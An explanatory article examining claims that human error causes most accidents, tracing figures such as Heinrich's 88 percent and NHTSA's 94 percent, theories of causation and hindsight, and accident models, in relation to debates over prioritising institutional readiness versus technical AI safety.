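# Human error, institutional readiness and the case for technical AI safety

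## What does the claim about human error say, and what is it used to argue?

Human error is a person's failure to do what they intended or what the task required. Safety researchers study it because people design, run, maintain and supervise every hazardous technology, and so have some part in most of its accidents. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human error is usually raised as part of an argument that work on the people and organisations around AI should come before work on the AI systems themselves. The reasons given are that most harm from a new technology comes from human mistakes and misuse, and that institutions' readiness lags behind the technology's capabilities.

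That argument runs three statements together:

- a claim about causes: human error and misuse cause most of the harm that comes from new technology;
- a claim about lag: regulators, courts, companies and public services trail behind what the technology can do;
- a claim about priority: effort should therefore go to people and institutions before technical safety.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A country with excellent regulators can still have careless drivers. Regulators can also be years behind the technology when most of the harm comes from faulty machines, in which case the lag is a reason to build better machines. The claim about priority is a recommendation. It assumes that an extra year of work on people would prevent more harm than an extra year of work on the technology, and neither of the other claims shows this. How often a cause occurs is poor evidence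 of how hard it is to remove. Even if forgetfulness causes most of the spills at a chemical plant, a device that locks the valve may be the easiest way to prevent them.

### What counts as human error

Much of the vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason. He came to the subject in the early 1970s, when his cat howled to be fed while he was making tea and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the story and gives his working definition of an error, which is any occasion when a planned series of mental or physical actions misses its goal for some reason other than chance. For example, a pedestrian knocked down by falling space debris does not reach the other side of the road, but has made no error.

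Reason's types differ in where the failure lies:

- In a slip the plan is sound and the action goes wrong, as with the cat food in the teapot.
- In a lapse the plan is sound and memory fails. Someone goes upstairs to fetch something and cannot recall what it was.
- In a mistake the action follows the plan and the plan is wrong. Someone with a cold takes leftover antibiotics, sure that they will help.
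- In a violation a person breaks a rule on purpose, usually with no wish to hurt anyone. A driver who is late for work ignores the speed limit.

The main reason to distinguish the types is that they call for different remedies. Experienced and well-motivated people make slips and lapses too, so telling people to take more care achieves little. Mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing feels wrong to the person who makes them. Reason doubted that harsher punishment would do much to prevent violations and preferred to make the rules workable. One accident can involve several types. In his account of Chernobyl in 1986, a slip left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then knowingly broke procedure by continuing their test of equipment meant to make the plant safer.

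Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines error more narrowly. Its *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) treats violations separately and reserves "error" for an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and has a bad outcome. A definition that covers both usages is an action or omission by a person that failed to achieve what was intended or required, as judged afterwards. That judgement depends partly on the outcome. HSE describes an operator who ignored a high-level alarm because he thought the tank took half an hour to fill, but someone had fitted a wider pipe and the tank overflowed. Nobody would have recorded an error if the alarm had been false.

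The claim about causes also depends on whose errors it counts. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, used an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. The institute attributed 52 percent of the causes to human performance, 33 percent to design faults and 7 percent to manufacturing faults. Reason added these up and concluded that at least 92 percent of the causes were man-made. By his reckoning, though, operators initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the others originated in maintenance or management decisions.

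So "people cause most accidents" can mean that most accidents result from a mistake by the person at the controls, which those reports contradict, or that someone made a bad decision at some point, which is almost true by definition for anything people build. The second, wider reading makes the claim about causes include the claim about lag, since Reason lists regulators among the people whose failures lie dormant in a system until something else sets them off. It also includes much of what engineers would call technical failure. For example, it counts a badly designed control panel as its designer's error, even though the remedy is to improve the panel.

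### Misuse and structural harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm, or its use against its rules or purpose. Clear cases differ from error because they are intentional, as when someone clones a voice to defraud a pensioner. Misuse is harder to separate from violations, because someone who breaks a system's rules of use without meaning harm fits both descriptions.

Many writers on policy use a division of AI risks that comes from the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. When they published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly sorted the risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and so on a single agent whose better conduct would have prevented it. They added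 a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from incentives, from competition, or from the way a technology changes its surroundings. They illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

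This scheme has no separate category for human error. "Accident" here means a machine's unintended behaviour, and human fallibility appears only in the background, in the engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. The share of accidents due to human error and the share of AI risk due to accidents are therefore different measures, though the same event can count towards both.

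The 2018 collision in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian is such an event. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make it an accident in the technical sense. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by braking, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. That looks like human error, or perhaps a violation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and that they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More careful engineers would have faced the same pressure.

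### Technical safety, alignment and institutional readiness

Technical safety is work on the AI system and its engineered safeguards, including training, testing, monitoring and containment. Alignment is the part of this work that tries to make the system pursue what its developers and users intend. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes three kinds of failure that technical safety addresses. A system may malfunction when its inputs differ from those it was trained on (a failure of robustness). It may pursue something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted (specification). Or its operators may be unable to monitor or control it properly while it runs (assurance). Alignment deals mainly with specification, so an organisation could make progress on monitoring and containment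 even if alignment proved very hard.

Institutional readiness is the ability of companies, regulators, courts and public services to notice, decide on and respond to what a technology can do. It includes staff, budgets and legal powers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave an early version of the claim about lag when they wrote that the biggest obstacle to changing structural pressures within a country tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. They argued that technical investment is insufficient by itself and that safety is a political problem as well as a technical one. This supports doing both kinds of work, and they did not go on to make the claim about priority.

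### One premise, three conclusions

Writers who agree that people are fallible recommend quite different things. In March 2026 an Air Canada jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck on the runway, and both pilots died. That same week the Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank in Texas, drew a lesson about automation from the crash in *AI and Human Error*. The essay opens with the recording of an air traffic controller saying "I messed up", then lists the shares of accidents due to human error, such as 90 to 95 percent for road traffic, a range that includes the often-quoted figure of 94 percent. It concludes that AI could probably eliminate most such accidents, because software does not tire or lose concentration and decides faster than people do.

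For that to hold, removing the person from the task would have to remove the cause as well. IPI counts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as human error. According to HSE's summary of the same accident, the operators failed to diagnose a stuck valve, but they had too little training and were working at a poorly designed control panel with about a hundred alarms sounding. A machine in their place might have coped better with the alarms, but it would have depended on the same plant and the same maintenance. The virtues on IPI's list would also help far more with slips and lapses than with mistakes or violations, and least of all with a manager's decision to save money. The automated system would also have to introduce few failures of its own, and people would have to do little to prevent accidents. Accident figures cannot show how much people do, because they leave out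 the accidents that alert operators prevented.

The LaGuardia case partly supports IPI. A controller had cleared the truck to cross during heavy traffic and an emergency with another plane, and an effective automatic warning might have helped. But the airport already had a crash-prevention system, and federal investigators found that it had raised no alert in the tower, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They also noted that the airport's fire vehicles lacked transponders, which tell such a system where a vehicle is, according to Fortune (2026), and that the truck had driven past red warning lights. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, warned against "pointing fingers at controllers" in what she called a heavy workload environment, WYSU (2026) reported. ABC7's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026) reported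 that the Federal Aviation Administration determined in August that two controllers had left work an hour early that night. If leaving early broke the rules, it was a violation, whereas clearing the truck was more likely a slip or a mistake. Better technology is one of the remedies here, but people still have to install equipment such as transponders.

On 14 April 2026, the technology writer and investor Om Malik used the same premise to make a different argument. He wrote that human error, more than AI, is the "clear and present danger", even though people forgive human failures and dread those of machines. Anthropic, the AI company, had exposed unreleased files and then accidentally published 512,000 lines of its internal code. Attackers had also got into Axios, a widely used piece of software, through a maintainer's account. His other examples include the 2021 Facebook outage, which began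 with a command that someone should have reviewed. He also points to an exposed password in the SolarWinds attack and an old account without a second login check in the Colonial Pipeline attack.

Several of these are attacks in which someone deliberately exploited another person's lapse, so the list supports a claim about error and misuse together better than one about error alone. The comparison with AI is a larger problem. Until very recently, people took nearly all the actions that could bring down a computer network, so they were bound to cause nearly all the failures, however reliable AI might be. To support his conclusion, Malik needs failure rates for people and AI systems doing similar work, and the balance between them must stay roughly the same as AI systems take on more of that work. He gives a reason to doubt this himself when he says that a person's mistake is usually local,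 while a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every codebase it touches.

Courtney Nash of the Resilience in Software Foundation and John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of Etsy, objected to Malik's treatment of human error as an explanation. Two weeks later, in *What’s wrong in my thinking about Errors?*, Malik (2026) summarised Nash's view that "human error" is a label people use to close an investigation, often by blaming a scapegoat. He conceded that he lacked expertise in the subject but still found his original premise relevant.

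Safety researchers have long drawn a third conclusion, that designers should expect people to err and build systems that survive it. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, contrasted a "person approach", which responds to errors with blame, retraining and more procedures, with a "system approach", which examines how and why the defences failed. No programme will stop every error, so systems must also limit the damage. HSE describes a tanker driver who broke off to answer a telephone and then drove away with the hose still attached, spilling about a tonne of flammable liquid. A device to guard against this would have done more good than telling the driver to concentrate, but the installation had none.

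This conclusion also depends on errors recurring in patterns that a designer can foresee. Reason thought they did, because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Organisations have to keep the defences in repair, and the defences must not hide too much from the people running the system. Reason warned in 1990 that layers of automatic protection make a system opaque to its operators, and that more "engineering fixes" could not solve the problems that remained. With AI, the designer also has to know roughly how the machine itself can fail before deciding where the defences go. This is harder than it is for a tanker with its hose attached, which can do only a limited number of things. Arnold and Toner doubt that even the most rigorous testing could anticipate every way in which an AI system might misread its instructions.

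## Where do the figures of 80 to 95 percent come from?

The percentages quoted for human error, such as the Institute for Policy Innovation's 90 to 95 percent for road traffic, come from a fairly small number of studies. In each study, researchers read accident records or visited crash scenes and sorted the causes into categories. The results depend heavily on the sorting rules. Some researchers allowed only one cause per accident while others allowed several, and some counted only errors by the person at the controls while others included errors by managers.

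### Industrial accidents: Heinrich's 88 percent

The oldest of the well-known figures comes from Herbert William Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts and 10 percent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions. He called the remaining 2 percent unpreventable.

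In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele (2011) went through all four editions of the book to reconstruct Heinrich's method. Heinrich took 12,000 cases at random from closed insurance claims and another 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed each accident to either a person's unsafe act or an unsafe mechanical condition, never both. He also advised readers choosing a remedy to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause".

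Heinrich had a practical reason for working this way. In his 1929 paper *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he complained that the insurers' codes for "causes" listed only machines and their parts. If an employee disobeyed instructions, took the guard off the gears of a lathe and got hurt, the codes recorded an accident with a metalworking machine. That didn't help an engineer trying to prevent the next accident, because the machine already had a guard. Heinrich wanted the cause recorded as disregard of instruction.

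An insurer looking for cheap ways to prevent claims could reasonably use such a rule, but it is a poor measure of causes because it classifies accidents by their easiest remedy. Heinrich's 88 percent is roughly the share of accidents in which he thought the worker's behaviour was the easiest thing to change. The rule also doesn't require anyone to ask why the worker took the guard off. A critic interviewed for Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* pointed out that a machine's design can encourage unsafe acts, for instance when workers have to bypass a safety interlock to clear the machine.

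Manuele describes a death that shows what the rule leaves out. A plant produced a toxic gas with no colour or smell. Its managers rejected an auditor's advice to replace the worn-out alarm system and then cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air. The alarm failed, and an employee who walked in without testing the air died. If Heinrich had classified this accident by the last and most easily corrected failure, he would have recorded one unsafe act and no unsafe condition.

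Investigators who allowed more than one cause got very different results. Manuele cites a 1953 study of 91,773 cases in Pennsylvania, which found hazardous mechanical or physical conditions in 92 percent of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 percent. Those figures add up to 185 percent, so at least 85 percent of the injuries must have involved both. Heinrich's method would have forced each of these into a single category. His split between 88 and 10 percent therefore reflects how he chose between categories, which readers cannot check. Manuele looked for the original files but could not find them. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition of the book, told him that he had found only the earlier editions to work from.

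The files might not have reliably shown what caused the accidents anyway. In Manuele's experience, insurance claim forms rarely had a place to record causes. The safety consultant Judith Erickson told Safety+Health that supervisors wrote many of the accident reports, and that some of them had a stake in blaming the employee. James Howe, formerly of the United Auto Workers union, thought Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data".

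Manuele prefers a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of the problems in any operation lie within the system and are management's responsibility. His case for the opposite ratio is much weaker than his criticism of Heinrich's method, and Deming's number doesn't seem to deserve more trust than Heinrich's. Manuele says he reached a comparable conclusion by reviewing more than 1,700 investigation reports, but he also says that about 80 percent of them had inadequate information about causes.

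### Road crashes: the 94 percent

The American figure of 94 percent for road crashes is based on far better data. Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to survey what happens just before a crash, mainly to help develop and evaluate technology such as lane-departure warnings. For the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers had permission from local police and emergency services to reach the scene before anyone cleared it, and they talked to drivers and witnesses while memories were fresh. The survey covered crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one light vehicle needed towing.

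The percentages that became famous are in a short statistical summary, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015). It uses 5,470 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash the researchers recorded four things:

- what the vehicle was doing beforehand;
- the critical event, which is the circumstance that led to the vehicle's first impact;
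- the critical reason, which is the immediate reason for that event;
- any associated factors that may have made the crash more likely.

If, for example, a driver looks at a phone and the car drifts into the next lane, the drift is the critical event and the distraction is the critical reason. If the driver is also tired, the tiredness is an associated factor. Researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes (±2.2), to the vehicle in 2 percent (±0.7) and to the environment in 2 percent (±1.3), and left it unknown in the rest.

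Among the drivers' critical reasons, 41 percent were recognition failures, such as inattention. Another 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, and 11 percent were performance errors, such as overcorrecting. Falling asleep was the most common of the rest. The margins of error cover only sampling uncertainty, not the chance that a researcher picked the wrong reason.

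NHTSA stated in the summary that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and should not be read as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. The 2 percent for vehicles is also weak because researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail. They mostly recorded what they could see from outside, such as tyres and brakes, and could easily have missed internal faults. A resident of Weston, Maine, nevertheless cited NHTSA's 94 and 2 percent to state legislators while arguing that no data showed vehicle inspections make roads safer.

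This method undercounts the role of road design even more. Researchers gave it as the critical reason in an estimated 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, but a badly designed road usually causes harm by affecting how people drive on it. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* describes a driver doing 40 mph where the limit is 30, on a road built so that 40 feels comfortable. The driver turns fast at a wide, poorly lit corner and kills someone on the crossing. The critical reason would correctly be given as the driver's failure to give way, but a city could still prevent many such deaths by rebuilding the corner.

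Earlier studies of road crashes produced similar figures under other rules. Bryant Walker Smith, in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, collected several:

- The Tri-Level Study, an American study published in 1979, found human errors and deficiencies to be a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 percent of the crashes examined.
- A British study from 1980 gave driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95 percent.
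- An American study from 2001 found that a driver's behavioural error "caused or contributed to" 99 percent.

These figures measure different things, since an error can contribute to a crash without being the main factor in it. NHTSA also considered the 1979 study seriously outdated and noted that it covered only one small part of the country. Still, researchers in two countries, using different definitions over several decades, nearly always found that a road user had done something wrong.

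### How the road figure became an argument for automated cars

American officials left out NHTSA's warning when they quoted its figure. Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, told Fox Business in January 2018 that 94 percent of accidents occur because of human error, Streetsblog reported. NHTSA's own website presented the figure as the "critical and tragic fact" behind automated vehicles' potential to save lives. It referred to "serious crashes", although a crash in which a car needs towing may not be serious. A report from the Ohio Department of Transportation's programme for new vehicle technology went further, saying that with automated vehicles the factor of human error "can then be omitted".

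This argument is reasonable because removing any one thing that a crash needed is enough to prevent it, even if that thing was not the deepest cause. An automated car replaces the driver, whose failure was usually the last thing to go wrong. A car that monitors the road continuously could prevent many crashes due to inattention, even on badly designed streets. But 94 percent is not an estimate of how many crashes automation would prevent. Smith, who called the figure a fine place to start a discussion of automation, noted that people can misuse automated vehicles and that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer. Only the crash records of automated cars can show their net effect on crashes.

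In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the Associated Press that the figure was misleading and dangerous, and that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility" for safety, including the Department of Transportation (Transport Topics, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). NHTSA promised to update the wording and removed the figure within days, according to Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). Homendy told Streetsblog that automated-vehicle advocates had used the figure to claim that their cars would simply fix the problem.

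She did not say what the right percentage was, and agreed that drivers bear some of the responsibility. She also called the number inaccurate, which is only partly right. NHTSA's count of final failures may well be accurate, but officials were wrong to write that crashes were "due to" those failures.

Homendy later took a stronger position, in January 2026, when the NTSB met to conclude its investigation of the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, which killed 67 people. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision over the Potomac*, Homendy (2026) said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", and quoted NHTSA's phrase about the last event in the causal chain in support. The phrase does not prove her claim, because an error can be both a consequence and a cause. For example, poor airspace design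 may lead a pilot into an error that then causes a collision.

### Industry and aviation: 70 to 80 percent

Outside road safety, people more often quote 70 to 80 percent. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1999) wrote that analysts of industrial accidents had often found human error to be a determining factor in that share of cases. He added that they normally found several errors and faults in each accident, because hazardous plants have several layers of defence, but typically identified the root cause as an error by someone directly involved, such as a process operator or a train driver.

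Aviation safety specialists Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) gave the same range in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration. They wrote that 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents can be attributed "at least in part" to human error. They objected to treating this as a figure for pilot error because, like Reason, they also count tired or badly coordinated crews, poor supervision, and decisions higher up in the organization, such as cutting training to save money.

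Other papers count only pilot error. *Persistent Problem* (Rash, 2012) reported that 69 percent of 1,653 American civil helicopter accidents from 2001 to 2010 were attributed to pilot error. That is close to the lower end of the usual range, but it covers a narrower category of error.

Sometimes the human share seems to be whatever remains after subtracting mechanical failure. *Safe place vs safe person* (Dell, 1999) cites Boeing figures from 1990 in which mechanical failures account for less than 12 percent of accidents, and the human elements of the system for 88 percent of fatal accidents. The match with Heinrich's 88 percent is a coincidence. The human share can also rise while people perform as before. Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents a year, 50 from mechanical failure and 50 from pilot error. If engineers eliminate 40 of the mechanical ones, pilot error accounts for 50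 of the remaining 60, or 83 percent. Something like this probably happened in aviation. Shappell and Wiegmann note that early aircraft were mechanically unsafe and more often than not "killed the pilot".

### Counting accidents and counting causes

Richard Holden, a human-factors researcher, reported in 2009 that investigators had named people as a cause in 26 of 27 aviation investigations (96 percent). This might suggest that investigators stop once they have found someone to blame. Holloway and Johnson tested this in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, using all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted between 1996 and 2004. Each separately listed every cause and contributing factor, and they then grouped these into individuals, organisations (companies and regulators), equipment and other causes. The ranges below show where their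 two readings differed.

| Type of accident | Reports | Reports citing individuals | Reports citing organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21 | 76% | 76–81% |
| Aviation | 30 | 70–73% | 63% |
| Rail | 28 | 61–75% | 82–93% |
| Marine | 16 | 56–63% | 88–94% |
| Pipeline | 11 | 27–36% | 91% |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 38% | 88–100% |
| All | 114 | 59–67% | 77–83% |

Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports cited individuals but no organisation, while 33 to 40 cited an organisation but no individuals. Aviation was the exception. Nine of its 30 reports cited individuals but no organisation, which gives Holden's result some support. Holden's count and Holloway and Johnson's used different samples and probably defined a human cause differently. Holloway and Johnson also left out the NTSB's shorter accident briefs, in which investigators may not look as far for causes.

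In their reports on 21 highway accidents, the percentage for operator error depends heavily on whether one counts reports or causes. Errors by drivers and other operators appear in 67 to 71 percent of the reports but make up only 31 to 34 percent of all the causes listed in them. Someone could quote the first range to blame drivers or the second to blame the system.

The high figures show that when a person is driving, flying or operating a machine, a human act is nearly always present near the end of the chain of events that leads to an accident. This is useful when designing a warning or an automatic brake that has to work in the last few seconds. The figures are weaker evidence of how much the act contributed, because these studies looked only at accidents. NHTSA found that about 18 percent of drivers in its survey were doing something else at the wheel, most often talking, but a sample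 of crashes cannot show how many drivers talked and arrived safely. Whether the act should be called the cause depends partly on where the investigator stops looking and on how obvious the danger seems in hindsight.

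## When is a human action the cause of an accident?

The usual test is whether the accident would have happened without the action. If a driver crashed while looking at her phone and would otherwise have braked in time, looking at the phone was a cause of the crash. By this test, nearly every accident has several causes, because several things had to go wrong together.

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the example of fire, which needs fuel, an ignition source and oxygen. Each is necessary, but only the three together are sufficient. She cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who called the whole set of conditions the cause. It would make little sense to ask what percentage of a fire is due to the oxygen.

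Mill's definition is too strict for most practical purposes. Many drunk drivers get home without crashing, so drunkenness alone would not count as a cause of crashes. Leveson notes that the Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette makers' trade group, used this reasoning for decades to deny that smoking causes lung cancer. It is more useful to count every necessary condition as a cause, and then ask how many accidents would not have happened without it.

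### Why causal shares can add up to 220 percent

Suppose a company reviews 100 accidents. It finds that 90 would not have happened without an operator's slip, 70 without a design flaw and 60 without weak supervision. These shares add up to 220 percent, which means only that the average accident had 2.2 of the three causes. The accidents might break down like this:

| What the accident needed | Accidents |
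|---|---|
| Slip, design flaw and weak supervision | 40 |
| Slip and design flaw | 25 |
| Slip and weak supervision | 15 |
| Slip only | 10 |
| Design flaw only | 5 |
| Weak supervision only | 5 |

Two investigators who must name one cause per accident can read the same files correctly and still reach different totals. One who names the slip whenever there was one will attribute 90 percent of the accidents to operators, 5 percent to design and 5 percent to supervision. That is much like the result of the American road survey, which used a similar rule. One who names the design flaw whenever there was one, and otherwise the slip, will attribute 70 percent to design, 25 percent to operators and 5 percent to supervision.

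The company can't decide what to do from either set of percentages alone. Eliminating every slip would prevent 90 accidents, but nobody knows how to do that. If better training prevented a fifth of the slips, spread evenly across the accidents, it would prevent 18 accidents. A redesign that removed the flaw would prevent 70, even though the first investigator put design at 5 percent. After the redesign, only 25 of the remaining 30 accidents would involve a slip, so the same training would prevent only 5. If the company could stop all slips first, the redesign would prevent only 5 more accidents.

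Investigators often can't be sure what would have happened without the slip, although the example assumes they can tell. If the operator on the next shift would have pressed the same wrong button an hour later, the accident would have happened without this operator's slip. Because investigators have to imagine the alternative, even a careful count depends partly on their judgement.

### Where investigators stop

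Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator who works backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere. Rasmussen argued in 1990 that investigators follow stop rules, usually without stating them. They stop when the information runs out, when they reach something familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on why they are investigating. A prosecutor looks for a person who should have acted differently, while an engineer looks for something to change, so they can stop at different points in the same sequence without either making a factual mistake.

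Leveson illustrates the problem with an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal ruptures at the operating pressure, and the fragments injure someone. An investigator might call the moisture the root cause, but could also look further back, because the moisture got in somehow, the tank probably had some protection against it, and a regulator may have approved the design. Leveson regards the point where an investigator stops as nearly always arbitrary and adds that politics or legal liability sometimes influences it.

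If an operator had let the moisture in by opening a valve, many investigators would stop looking for earlier causes there. Rasmussen thought this was partly because it is hard to trace causes back through a person. A confusing display may have led to the mistake, but it is a permanent feature of the workplace, not an event just before the mistake. Leveson gives the example of the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report listed four causes, all things the crew did or failed to do. One was the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when navigating with the flight computer became confusing and demanded too much work. Leveson asks why the investigators gave the pilots' confusion as the cause and not the confusing computer.

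Heinrich's advice to stop at a fixable cause works badly when the investigator can fix only a few things. An airline can retrain its pilots within weeks but cannot redesign the flight computer, so its investigators will probably blame pilot error more often than the manufacturer's customers as a whole would consider fair.

### Hindsight and judgements of character

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgement. Students in Israel, divided at random into five groups, read a passage of about 150 words on a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn who won. The other four each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of them received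 false information. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

Students who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those told, correctly, that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. A false report also raised estimates, with the average for a Gurkha victory rising from 21.3 to 38.4 percent among students told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

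The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Something similar can easily happen after an accident, when one warning out of hundreds turns out to have mattered. Telling people to ignore what happened may not help much. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

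These results come from short historical passages, and accident investigators have far more to work with, such as recordings and instrument logs. The ten-point shift is also moderate, and most students who knew the outcome still thought that things could have gone differently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025. Researchers have studied hindsight bias in hundreds of other papers, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so it probably does not depend on Fischhoff's particular design, but its size in a real investigation is harder to guess.

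Hindsight makes a designer's or manager's mistake look as obvious as an operator's. Another bias, which the psychologist Lee Ross named the fundamental attribution error in 1977, has more to do with how people judge character. It is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by what they are like and to give too little weight to their situation. Ross and two colleagues ran a quiz game in which they chose at random who would write difficult questions from their own knowledge and who would answer them. Observers knew the roles were random and still rated the questioners as more knowledgeable.

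Someone making this error would think the operator in HSE's example was careless to ignore a high-level alarm. The operator himself would probably mention the wider pipe. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks that technical vocabulary often hides the same judgement. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, he objects to terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". An investigator who uses them records that a pilot missed something that later proved important, but does not explain why.

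### Three models of how accidents happen

Safety researchers have developed several models to help investigators look beyond the last person involved. The best known is Reason's 1990 model, known as the Swiss cheese model. In this model, an organisation protects itself with layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures and trained staff. Active failures and latent conditions create holes in these layers. Active failures are errors and violations by people working directly with the system, and they have an immediate effect. Latent conditions are weaknesses in design, management or rules that go unnoticed until they combine with other events to cause an accident. An accident happens when the holes in every layer line up.

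In the tank overflow, ignoring the alarm was an active failure and the change of pipe had created a latent condition. Reason would count both as causes. He thought it more useful to look for latent conditions, because managers can find and correct them before anyone gets hurt, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to predict.

Layers of defence work best when they fail independently. If each of three layers fails one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in a million. But suppose maintenance cuts disable all three together one time in 1,000. An accident is then about a thousand times more likely, although an inspector who checked any single layer might notice little difference. Leveson warns that budget cuts and pressure to increase output can defeat all the layers at once.

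She is harsher about the model as a whole, which she sees as the old idea of a chain of events drawn as slices of cheese. She thinks it puts too much emphasis on workers' errors and has no apparent place for errors in design. The criticism about design seems unfair to Reason, who counted designers' decisions among the sources of latent conditions. Her point about common causes is better, because a picture of separate slices encourages people to think about the holes one at a time.

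The American sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about adding defences. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he classified systems by two properties:

- Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, people can usually see what a failure will affect next.
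- Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order, with little slack. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university, people have time to notice a problem and work around it.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. Complexity prevents operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them no time to find out. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. A stuck valve or a wrong decision may set one off, but in Perrow's account the main cause is the structure of the system. The overflowing tank would not be a normal accident, because anyone who knew about the new pipe could have predicted it.

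Dekker applies the idea to rules that let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. Better altitude instruments may make each aircraft more reliable, but the airspace as a whole has less slack when something goes wrong. Like Reason, Perrow thought that added safety devices could make a system harder to understand. He argued for giving up nuclear power. The theory's weakness is that it predicts an accident "sooner or later" without giving a rate. Twenty years without an accident would not refute it, and a company choosing between two designs could not use it to work out which will fail less often.

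Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from the idea that safety is a matter of control. Engineers first set limits that the system must never break, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. They then ask who or what is supposed to enforce each limit, which might be a pilot, a computer, a manager or a regulator. Each of these controllers takes actions, receives feedback on the results, and relies on a model of the process it controls, which for a person is a mental model. An accident happens when the controls do not keep the system within its limits, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality.

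The tank operator fits this description well. His estimate of the filling time had been right for the old pipe, and he needed a way to learn that it no longer was. Leveson describes software errors in the same terms. A spacecraft's software may register a landing too early and shut off the descent engines. The software has followed its instructions exactly and no component has broken, but the engineers gave it instructions that did not suit the situation. Investigators who look only for a broken part or a human slip could miss the cause of this kind of accident.

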